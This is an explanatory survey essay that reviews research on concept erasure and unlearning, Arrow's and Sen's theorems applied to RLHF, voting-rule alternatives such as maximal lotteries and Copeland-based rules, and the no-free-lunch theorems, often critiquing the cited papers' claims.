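Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of several language models to remove information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The models then predicted text much worse. The loss of LLaMA 30B rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, and that of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by guessing from word frequencies alone. Deleting random directions instead had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded grammar. It also shows that removing a small amount of information can severely damage a model if the rest of its computation depends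 on that information, so the number of bits removed doesn't measure the damage.

Most work on unlearning aims instead to make a model lose a fact, a skill or the influence of some of its training data. The erasure bounds have very little bearing on this, because they concern whether a representation reveals an attribute that varies from one input to the next, such as the author's gender. A dangerous recipe isn't an attribute of the input. One could label each prompt by whether it asks for the recipe and erase that label, but the model would then stop recognising such requests and might still have the recipe in its weights. A model can also recognise a request for a recipe that it doesn't know.

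Unlearning must also keep working when the inputs or the model change, whereas an erasure theorem holds both fixed. A model might stop giving the recipe in reply to ordinary questions but still produce it when someone asks in another language, or after a little further training. Hiding an attribute in the representations of one set of texts doesn't guarantee that the recipe stays hidden in either case. A proof of successful erasure therefore doesn't show that unlearning has worked, nor do the bounds show that it is impossible.

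### Stronger claims for image models

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) claim guarantees of this kind for image generators. Their method, SCORE, trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that predicts from an image whether the prompt contained a concept such as "dog". If even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the images are independent of whether the prompt contained the concept. According to the paper, SCORE alters the model so that it cannot generate the concept "in any context".

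Even if a model's images are independent of whether the prompt asked for a concept, the concept can still appear in them. A generator that drew a dog in response to every prompt would satisfy independence, because nobody could tell from its images whether the prompt had asked for a dog. A separate part of SCORE's training discourages this outcome by keeping the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original, but the theorems about independence don't rule it out.

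Several of the other results fail as stated:

- **Any prompt.** One lemma says that independence on one set of prompts carries over to any others, including prompts written to defeat the erasure. Independence is a fact about a particular mix of prompts and the images they produce, and new prompts can produce different images.
- **Remaining leakage.** The paper bounds the leakage by log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the best discriminator's error rate, and concludes that leakage vanishes as e approaches 50%. But the printed bound grows without limit as e approaches 50%, so it rules out nothing there.
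- **Several concepts.** Another theorem says that erasing each concept separately erases them jointly. XOR is a counterexample. If an image shows only whether two coin tosses differed, it reveals nothing about either coin but a full bit about the pair.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. A concept detector found the erased concept in 0.4% of SCORE's images, compared with 1.2% for the best rival, and prompts designed to get round the erasure worked 2.3% of the time, compared with 18.5%. Fu and colleagues concede that unusual paraphrases may bring back traces of an erased concept.

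## Does Arrow's theorem limit how AI can learn from many people's preferences?

Standard RLHF combines the preferences of labellers, the people who compare a model's answers, and it cannot meet all of Arrow's conditions. But most voting rules also fail the condition that RLHF fails, and much of what people have concluded about alignment doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Arrow's conditions and the Condorcet cycle

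Arrow wanted a rule that takes each person's ranking of some options and returns a ranking for the group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise what he required:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The group ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
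- **Unanimity.** If everybody ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The group ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose preferences the group always adopts.

With two options, majority voting meets all five conditions. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule does.

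Suppose three labellers rank three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle, so majority voting on each pair produces no ranking. No reward function can match these majorities either, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle.

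Arrow's theorem shows that switching to another rule doesn't solve the problem. One proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the group ranking does too. By unanimity, the coalition of everyone is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive one.

Divide a decisive coalition into two parts, P and Q, and give people the rankings from the Condorcet cycle:

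- P ranks A, B, C
- Q ranks B, C, A
- everyone outside the coalition ranks C, A, B

Everyone in P and Q ranks B above C, so the group ranking does too. If the group ranking also puts A above C, P has won against everyone else on A and C. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, because B is above C, and Q has won against everyone else on A and B. By IIA, the winning part will win on that pair whenever people divide over it in the same way, wherever they rank the third option.

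That power spreads to other pairs. Suppose P wins on A against C. Let P rank A, C, B, and let everyone else put C first. The group ranks A above C because P wins on that pair, and C above B because everybody agrees, so it ranks A above B. The others could have ranked A and B in either order, and under IIA only views about A and B affect how the group ranks those two. P therefore wins on A against B whatever the others think. Similar steps cover every pair, so P is decisive. Repeating the whole argument shrinks the coalition to one person, who is a dictator.

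### Mishra's case against universal alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, treating labellers as the voters. Even if the labellers perfectly represent the users, a developer needs some rule for combining their preferences, and every rule will violate one of Arrow's conditions for some set of preferences. No rule is uniquely correct, so two companies whose labellers have the same preferences may train differently aligned models. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three well-known voting rules rank the same options in three different orders from the same 23 votes.

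Mishra's second argument uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that needs neither IIA nor transitivity. Sen required unanimity and a minimal kind of liberalism, in which at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options that concerns only that person. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it and least like nobody to read it.

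If Prude decides whether to read the book, leaving it unread beats Prude reading it. If Lewd decides whether to read it, Lewd reading it beats leaving it unread. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so each of the three outcomes loses to another.

Mishra concludes that a democratic version of RLHF cannot protect the private ethical preferences of more than one labeller, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Mishra therefore recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

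Mishra makes a good case for disclosure, but the paper's other conclusions go too far. Arrow's and Sen's theorems show that each rule for combining preferences fails for some set of preferences. Mishra writes that any AI trained with RLHF will therefore be misaligned with every user in some respect. That doesn't follow, since the actual users might not have such preferences, and a conflict between some users needn't harm all of them. Aligning a model with a smaller group helps only if its members want similar things, because the theorems already hold for two people.

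Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem also fails. Two labellers compare three answers about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". If each labeller has the final say that Mishra describes, the result is "not fascist". This doesn't conflict with unanimity, because there is no other answer that both labellers prefer.

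Sen's conflict arises because people care about each other's private affairs. A chatbot can give different users different answers, so it can respect each user's wishes about their own conversations. Prude and Lewd would then not get the reading arrangement they both prefer, but that seems a small loss. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) distinguishes preferences that developers can personalise from judgments that must affect all users. Arrow's theorem matters more for the judgments.

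### How does RLHF differ from an election?

Dai and Fleisig warn against a "naive interpretation" of Arrow's theorem that says democracy with direct public input is untenable. They also list several ways RLHF differs from voting. Only some of these differences offer a way around the theorem.

Voters in the standard theory rank every option, whereas labellers compare only a few sampled answers, and the model must then handle prompts and answers that nobody has judged. This makes the task harder, but fitting a reward function to a sample of comparisons still turns people's preferences into a group ranking. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves versions of Arrow's theorem for rules that see only a sample of people and issues. It also shows that majority voting on a large enough sample works well when each issue has two possible outcomes. RLHF comparisons do have two outcomes, but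 a reward function has to combine them into a consistent ranking, and it can't match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle.

A reward function gives every answer a number, so it always produces a complete and transitive ranking, and one of Arrow's other conditions must fail. In standard RLHF that condition is IIA, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out. Suppose three labellers rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, A wins by three to two. If they compare all the pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The standard method then works like the Borda count, a voting rule, and scores B higher, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The developer's choice of which answers to sample can therefore affect which one the model learns to prefer. This defect is much milder than having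 a dictator, and Conitzer and colleagues say that the general lesson of research since Arrow is to weaken IIA.

Using the strength of people's preferences can avoid the conflict entirely. If labellers score answers, and a point means the same for everyone, adding up the scores respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares A with B using only the scores of A and B. Without that common scale, the winner can depend on the units each labeller uses. Suppose one labeller gives A 10 and B 0, and another gives A 4 and B 6. A wins by 14 to 6. If the second labeller had used a scale ten times as long, B would have won by 60 to 50. *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) proves a similar result for machine learning from three or more sources of data. If the method must ignore such changes of scale, because nobody can compare the sources' units, it can meet the other conditions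 only by learning from a single source.

RLHF usually infers how strongly people prefer one option from how consistently they choose it. The standard model assumes that someone who only slightly prefers A to B will choose A only slightly more than half the time. Comparing these rates across people assumes that equally strong preferences produce equally consistent choices, so a careless labeller will seem to have weak preferences.

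Dai and Fleisig rely on a common scale when they adapt voting conditions to RLHF. In their version of respect for majorities, one answer must score higher than another if people prefer it by a large enough margin on average. Scoring each answer by its average value to people always meets this condition, so cycles cannot arise. But if two labellers prefer A by one point each and a third prefers B by five, the average favours B even though most labellers prefer A.

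A language model can also give different answers on different occasions, so a developer could pick a labeller at random for each reply and follow that person's ranking. This respects unanimity and IIA, and no labeller is always the dictator. It may be fair for controversial questions, where Conitzer and colleagues think there is a case against always giving the same answer. But if 5% of labellers approve of helping with a dangerous request, the model would help 5% of the time. Standard RLHF doesn't avoid Arrow's result this way, because it combines the labellers' preferences into a single ranking before the model learns from them.

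The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to restrict the domain, meaning the set of rankings that labellers can have. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each labeller has a favourite length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. Among three answers of different lengths, nobody will rank the middle one last. In the Condorcet cycle every answer is somebody's last choice, so preferences of this kind, called single-peaked, cannot produce it. Morreau (2014) makes the same point in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, using a result by Duncan Black.

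Real answers differ in more than one way, however. Dai and Fleisig represent each person's preferences as weights on features of the text. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, under this representation, alignment is an instance of "linear social choice", whose domain is narrower than Arrow's but still allows cycles. With two features, three answers can form a triangle, and suitable weights will then produce any ranking of them, including the three rankings in the Condorcet cycle.

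### How often do majorities form a cycle?

Majority voting has a problem only when majority preferences form a cycle, so it matters how common cycles are, which political scientists have debated for decades. William Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) used Arrow's theorem to attack the idea that the will of the people should be government policy. Riker thought that if majority preferences can cycle, there may be no coherent popular will. According to *Democracy Defended* (2003), he held that the only thing left to expect from democracy was the random removal of public officials.

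Mackie replied to Riker that cycles and related problems are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter. He checked every serious example, including Riker's explanation of the American Civil War, and found almost all the factual claims mistaken. According to the review essay *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Mackie is stronger on the facts than on the theory. That seems fair, because the rarity of cycles counts against Riker's conclusion that elections are generally meaningless, but not against Arrow's proof. Riker drew that conclusion from the fact that a voting rule can fail, and Mishra reasons similarly from voting rules to alignment.

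Later counts support Mackie. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes:

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Both American exceptions were very close. In a Minneapolis ward with about 10,000 voters, one of the three majorities in the cycle had a margin of only 15 votes. In an Oakland school board election, one had a margin of 46 votes.

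But Riker also argued, without relying on cycles, that different voting methods can pick different winners. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but Bob Kiss won under the instant-runoff rules, and Kurt Wright would have won a simple count of first choices. Such disagreement between methods is a better precedent for RLHF than cycles are, and it supports Mishra's call for disclosure.

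The online polls look more worrying, but some may lack a winner because of ties, which are common in small polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles. In its large collection of rankings, 86% of cases have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that beats or ties with every rival. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to at least one other, which guarantees a cycle. For rankings of cities, the corresponding figures are 37%, 28% and 35%. These counts miss cycles among the less popular options, which a reward function also has to score.

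For language models, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of possible answers grows, and conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. That conclusion is too strong, because one cycle among a huge number of answers is enough for the theorem, even if a reward function could agree with nearly all the majorities.

The model behind the theorem also leaves out lasting disagreement between groups of people who want different things. Each answer has a weight, and every labeller draws a ranking at random using the same weights. The chance that a labeller ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If the weights differ, a large enough panel will almost always favour the answer with the higher weight, and the cycles disappear. If the weights are equal, opinion is evenly split on every pair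 and chance decides the majority. The theorem's cycles therefore come from chance in a limited panel. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, misreport the result as showing that cycles become nearly certain as the number of annotators grows.

There is little direct evidence of natural cycles in preference data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a method on artificial cycles, constructed by switching criteria, such as comparing two answers on honesty and the next two on helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used cycles made in much the same way. Ordinary RLHF data may not reveal many natural cycles, because each labeller sees only a few answers and often nobody knows the majority view on all three pairs that would form a cycle.

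Dong and colleagues tested reward models on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations. As the models distinguished more finely between answers, forcing people's choices into a single score produced more error. That error can occur even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the standard model predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the scores cannot fit all three figures, even though the majorities consistently rank A above B and B above C.

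A cycle may also do less harm than it seems to. The three labellers in the Condorcet example make nine comparisons in total. Following the majority on every pair would agree with six of them, while the best ranking agrees with five and conflicts with four. The cycle accounts for one of those conflicts. The other three arise because the labellers disagree with each other, which no voting rule can change.

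## What did researchers build once they stopped asking for a perfect voting rule?

Researchers have applied voting theory to RLHF despite Arrow's theorem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) lists nine other papers connecting the two subjects that appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while its own research was under way. In much of this work, researchers try to identify the voting rule RLHF already uses, then look for one with better properties.

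### The voting rule inside RLHF

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when RLHF pools comparisons from many labellers, it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward function that can give any answer any score.

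The result follows from how developers fit the scores. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins against every rival, so it must also have more actual wins.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* turns the earlier example of five labellers into a choice of colours. Two labellers rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five labellers put blue first.

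The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants makes an answer 1 point less valuable to the 80% of students who don't need the information and 20 points more valuable to the rest. This raises the average value by 3.2 points, but 80% of students prefer the answer without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always identify the answer with the higher average value from comparisons alone.

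Their own method gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when labellers disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the reward model which were which. They then had the reward models score a safe and a harmful answer to each of a set of prompts written to defeat a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. One version of the new method did so for 32%, but this fell to 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

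### Choosing answers by lottery

*Jackpot!* proposes replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks the winner at random, using probabilities that depend on the votes. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each name an answer. A player's payoff is the number of people who prefer that player's answer minus the number who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random whose average payoff is never below zero, whatever the opponent does.

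If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, so blue wins in the colour example. In a Condorcet cycle of three people, the game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, so each answer gets a probability of one third.

Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that, under some technical assumptions, this rule is the only one that treats all voters alike and satisfies versions of unanimity and IIA adapted to lotteries. Their result is compatible with Arrow's because the rule ranks lotteries instead of single options and has to work only for certain kinds of preferences between lotteries.

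A language model already chooses its answers at random, so it can learn to act as a lottery. The training method is Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. It replaces the reward function with a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. This model can represent cyclic preferences, which a reward function can't because it gives each answer a single score. The language model then learns to give answers that people would prefer to an opponent's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that people with no preference choose at random and training doesn't tie the language model to its original behaviour.

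The paper tests this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red, but switched to blue when green was no longer an option. A method from the Nash family answered blue in both cases. When the simulated people's preferences formed a cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while the Nash method gave each colour about a third of the time. These results agree with the theory, but the test was easy because there were only three possible answers and the Nash method used the exact percentages from the data, so it never had to predict preferences.

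Maximal lotteries have their own drawbacks. They consider only how many people prefer each answer, so they would also leave out the Pell Grant information. A small shift in opinion can also completely change what the model says. When there are two possible answers and support for one rises from 49% to 51%, the model goes from never giving that answer to always giving it.

### How much value can a voting rule lose?

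Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss directly. They assume that each user gives every answer a value u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A perfect method has a distortion of 1.

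If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. At β = 5 this is 2.53, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the achievable value.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose there are many possible answers, and β is 5. One user in five values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other four value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group picks A over any rival 99% of the time, while the second group picks the rival only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. A therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. These win rates don't distinguish A from its rivals, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

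Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion and that RLHF does not. The gap widens when developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, as they usually do. The table gives approximate figures for large β.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |
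| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |

The exponential result requires an unusual situation. Suppose β is 10 and nearly all users value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while two users in 10,000 value B at 1 and the other answers at 0. A and B both almost always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of those two users. If A and B appear equally often and at least 99.999% of their comparisons are against C, RLHF gives B a higher score than A. This would be harmless if the model could learn to answer C. But if the original model almost never gives C, and the limit prevents a large change, training pushes the model towards B, which users value about 500 times less than A on average.

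This example depends on labellers comparing answers that the original model rarely gives. Developers often have labellers compare answers from the model itself. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can still be worse than Nash learning's in that case, but they leave open how bad it can be. Their measure also assumes that average value is the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

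The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting scores to users' comparisons, much as RLHF does. The top-ranked model may therefore be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### When the reward function cannot give every score

Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed a reward function that can give any answer any score, but a real one scores answers based on their features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, linear social choice, in which both the labellers' preferences and the reward function are weighted sums of those features.

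Ge and colleagues consider two conditions, unanimity (which they call Pareto optimality) and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce it, the method must return that ranking. The Borda count meets the first condition but not the second. Ge and colleagues prove that in the linear case standard RLHF fails both, and so does fitting a reward function with a wide range of other loss functions, which penalise it for disagreeing with labellers.

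Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a method can contradict every labeller, using an example with only one. There are two features, and A is (1, 0), B is (0, 0) and C is (−0.01, 0.01). The labeller gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and so ranks A first, C second and B third. If the overall size of the reward function's weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because separating A clearly from the other two reduces the loss far more than ranking B and C correctly. The reward function then ranks B above C, contradicting the labeller. With several labellers, this can happen without an explicit limit, because disagreement between them already penalises large differences in score.

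Ge and colleagues first tried using only the direction of each majority. This secures majority consistency, but they prove that every linear rule of this kind violates unanimity in some case. The rule they settled on starts from the Copeland score, which is the number of rivals that an answer beats by a majority. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights could put in that position, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule meets both conditions and two more:

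- an answer that most labellers rank first comes first
- moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

This rule isn't perfect either, because it fails separability, a further condition that concerns combining groups of voters. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) goes further with an algorithm that violates the two main conditions less often than standard linear RLHF on synthetic and real preference data. It leaves open how to run the algorithm efficiently when there are many answers.

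Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail if the reward function is made more flexible, whether as a polynomial of any fixed degree or as a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two units up and suitable limits on its weights. For polynomials, they fix the degree first and then construct a set of answers on which unanimity fails, using 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. But for any given set of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign any scores, and standard RLHF then respects unanimity if labellers compare every pair. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a large reward model will fail on a particular dataset.

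Hollender and Kraiczy also found a remedy that keeps ordinary training but changes the data. If the differences between compared answers point equally in all directions and have the same length, a linear reward function respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still violate majority consistency. Real comparisons won't meet these conditions so neatly, but developers can choose which answers to compare. The result is most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because a few principles will all favor the same answer much more often than thousands of people.

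### Can labellers gain by lying?

In the colour example, red won by 7 points to 6. Suppose two of the three people who want blue claim to prefer green to red. Red now gets 5 points, blue 6 and green 4, so blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue from the theory of the Borda count, rather than from observed cheating, that labellers under RLHF may have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

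Choosing another ordinary voting rule does not remove the incentive to lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule has no dictator, involves no chance and lets any of three or more options win, some voter can sometimes gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that neural networks trained to act as voting rules are subject to the same theorem. Researchers can still measure how often manipulation succeeds and train the networks to make it rarer.

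Researchers can also avoid the theorem's assumptions, for example by picking a labeller at random and following that person's preferences. Labellers gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only if they are chosen. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that a single model can give every person the same expected results as this lottery, to any desired accuracy.

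Another approach is to restrict the domain. The same paper assumes that a model chooses between only two answers at a time, and that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of features, added up over all the choices. A separate majority vote on each choice then gives nobody a reason to lie, because a false vote can only make that choice worse for the person who casts it and has no effect on the other choices. Majority votes ignore how much people care, so this protection reduces average welfare.

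These assumptions also make it easier to calculate what each person gains or loses from a model. The paper summarises a model's behaviour as a list of numbers, called its "impact", which records how far the model's choices move each feature compared with tossing a coin. Multiplying the impact by a person's weights gives that person's welfare. A developer can then look for the model with the highest average welfare among those that harm no group by more than a set amount. The paper illustrates this with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. It assumes the developer knows everyone's weights, but learning them is the hard part in practice.

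### Who decides what to count?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that the theory of voting, or social choice, should guide alignment well before anyone picks a voting rule. Developers have to decide who gives feedback, and could borrow methods for selecting a representative citizens' assembly. They also have to decide what to ask, since some people might prefer to compare answers while others would rather give ratings or write down principles. Developers can choose what form the result takes, too. On a disputed question, they could use a rule for electing committees to select several answers that together represent people's views, and have the chatbot list them all. Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach to produce fairer systems, more accurate feedback on factual questions and wider public acceptance.

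One objection is that aggregation moves value judgments without removing them. Somebody still has to choose the voters, the answers they compare and the rule that combines their preferences, and voting on the rule would require another rule. The choice of rule changes the result in the Pell Grant example, where maximising average value includes the information and following the majority leaves it out.

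Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, faces the same difficulty. An and Du ask whose principles should go on the list and how to resolve conflicts between them. The Anthropic researchers who introduced the method said they had chosen their initial principles in a "fairly ad-hoc way".

The objection is correct, but it counts against the claim that voting theory makes alignment neutral, which Conitzer and colleagues do not make. Standard RLHF also uses a particular rule, which most developers probably never chose deliberately. Stating the rule openly at least lets people argue about it.

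### Has anyone deployed these methods?

There is no good evidence that AI companies have adopted these methods. *Algorithmic Impact*, which appeared in August 2026, still calls RLHF the standard approach for the most advanced models and says it is unclear what should replace it. The papers proposing maximal lotteries and the Copeland-based rule report no use in a deployed chatbot. Companies could still be using these methods without saying so, because they don't have to publish how they train their models.

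A company that adopted one of these rules would also have to check that the trained system follows it. An and Du describe experiments in which neural networks predicted a voting rule's winners accurately but often violated the conditions that the rule satisfies. They list as an open problem how to certify that an alignment method follows its intended rule.

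## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general learning?

Arrow's theorem covers every combination of rankings, including ones that no group of people has ever held. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, cover an even larger domain, namely every pattern that a learner could face. Averaged over all these patterns, every learning method does equally well, and no better than guessing. Some critics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can, have cited the theorems as proof that it cannot exist.

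### A proof by counting

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of new ones. Suppose there are only three possible inputs, a, b and c, each labelled 0 or 1, which makes eight possible labellings. The program gets the labels of a and b and has to predict the label of c.

If a and b are both 0, two labellings remain possible, 000 and 001. Whichever label a learner predicts for c, it is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of labels for a and b. Over all eight labellings, every learner therefore gets c right four times and wrong four times, an average error of 50%, whether it expects patterns to continue or to break.

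The argument holds for any number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 900 known labels, each of the other 100 labels is 0 in exactly half of the labellings that fit the data. The theorem counts errors only on inputs the learner hasn't seen, since otherwise a learner could improve its score by memorising. Wolpert's full 1996 version also allows for noisy labels and randomised learners.

Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem in 1997 for search, where a program tries inputs one at a time, looking for the one with the lowest value. The eight labellings can serve as the functions to search. Suppose a program tries a first, then b if the value at a was 0 or c if it was 1, and then the remaining input. Across the eight functions, it finds each possible sequence of values, from 000 to 111, exactly once. The same is true of any other program that never tries an input twice, so any score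 based on the values found has the same average for all such programs. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a program that moves uphill in search of the lowest value does as well on average as one that moves downhill.

### What is wrong with the average?

The average weights all eight labellings equally, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided each label. The labels of a and b then carry no information about c. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) conclude in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the uniform average is in effect an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

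We can measure how strange these worlds are by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A million zeros have a very short program, but a typical list of a million coin tosses has none much shorter than the list itself, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have n − k bits or less, while there are 2^n strings of n bits, so at most a share 2^(1−k) of the strings can be shortened by k bits or more. For k = 20, that is about one in half a million. Wolpert's average therefore puts nearly all its weight on worlds with no pattern worth finding.

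Some no-free-lunch results don't use an average. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a way to defeat any program that predicts a sequence of bits: make each new bit the opposite of what the program predicts. A computer can generate this sequence by running the program and flipping its predictions, so no program can learn every sequence that a computer can produce.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) shows that any predictor also fails on vastly more infinite sequences of bits than it succeeds on, where success means always being right from some point on. After that point, the predictor's own predictions determine every remaining bit, so each success corresponds to a finite opening string. There are only countably many such strings, but uncountably many infinite sequences. In a more technical sense, failures still predominate when both the predictor and the sequence have to be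 computable. These results rule out a universal learner, but they cover all logically possible worlds, regardless of which ones anybody is likely to live in.

### Wolpert's own account

Wolpert uses a uniform distribution over problems to show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to. The method's expected performance is its average score across all possible problems, weighted by each problem's probability. Wolpert writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be taken as advocating a uniform distribution.

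Suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 45% in the three-input example, and that the other six labellings share the remaining 10% equally. A learner that gives c the same label as b is now right 93% of the time, and one that gives c the opposite label is right 7%. If 001 and 110 have the 45% probabilities instead, the figures are reversed. Anyone who replies to Wolpert that the real world is not uniform therefore also has to argue that it departs from uniformity in a way that suits the method.

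Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, in which researchers test several learning methods on data held back from training and choose the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one with the most errors. The two do equally well when averaged over all possible worlds. No scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert says nobody has ever formally stated the assumption about the world that justifies preferring cross-validation.

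Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a more modest justification is available. Many standard methods take data and a set of hypotheses that the user supplies, and theorists can prove that such a method will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set. The guarantee is relative to the set, so it doesn't conflict with Wolpert's theorem.

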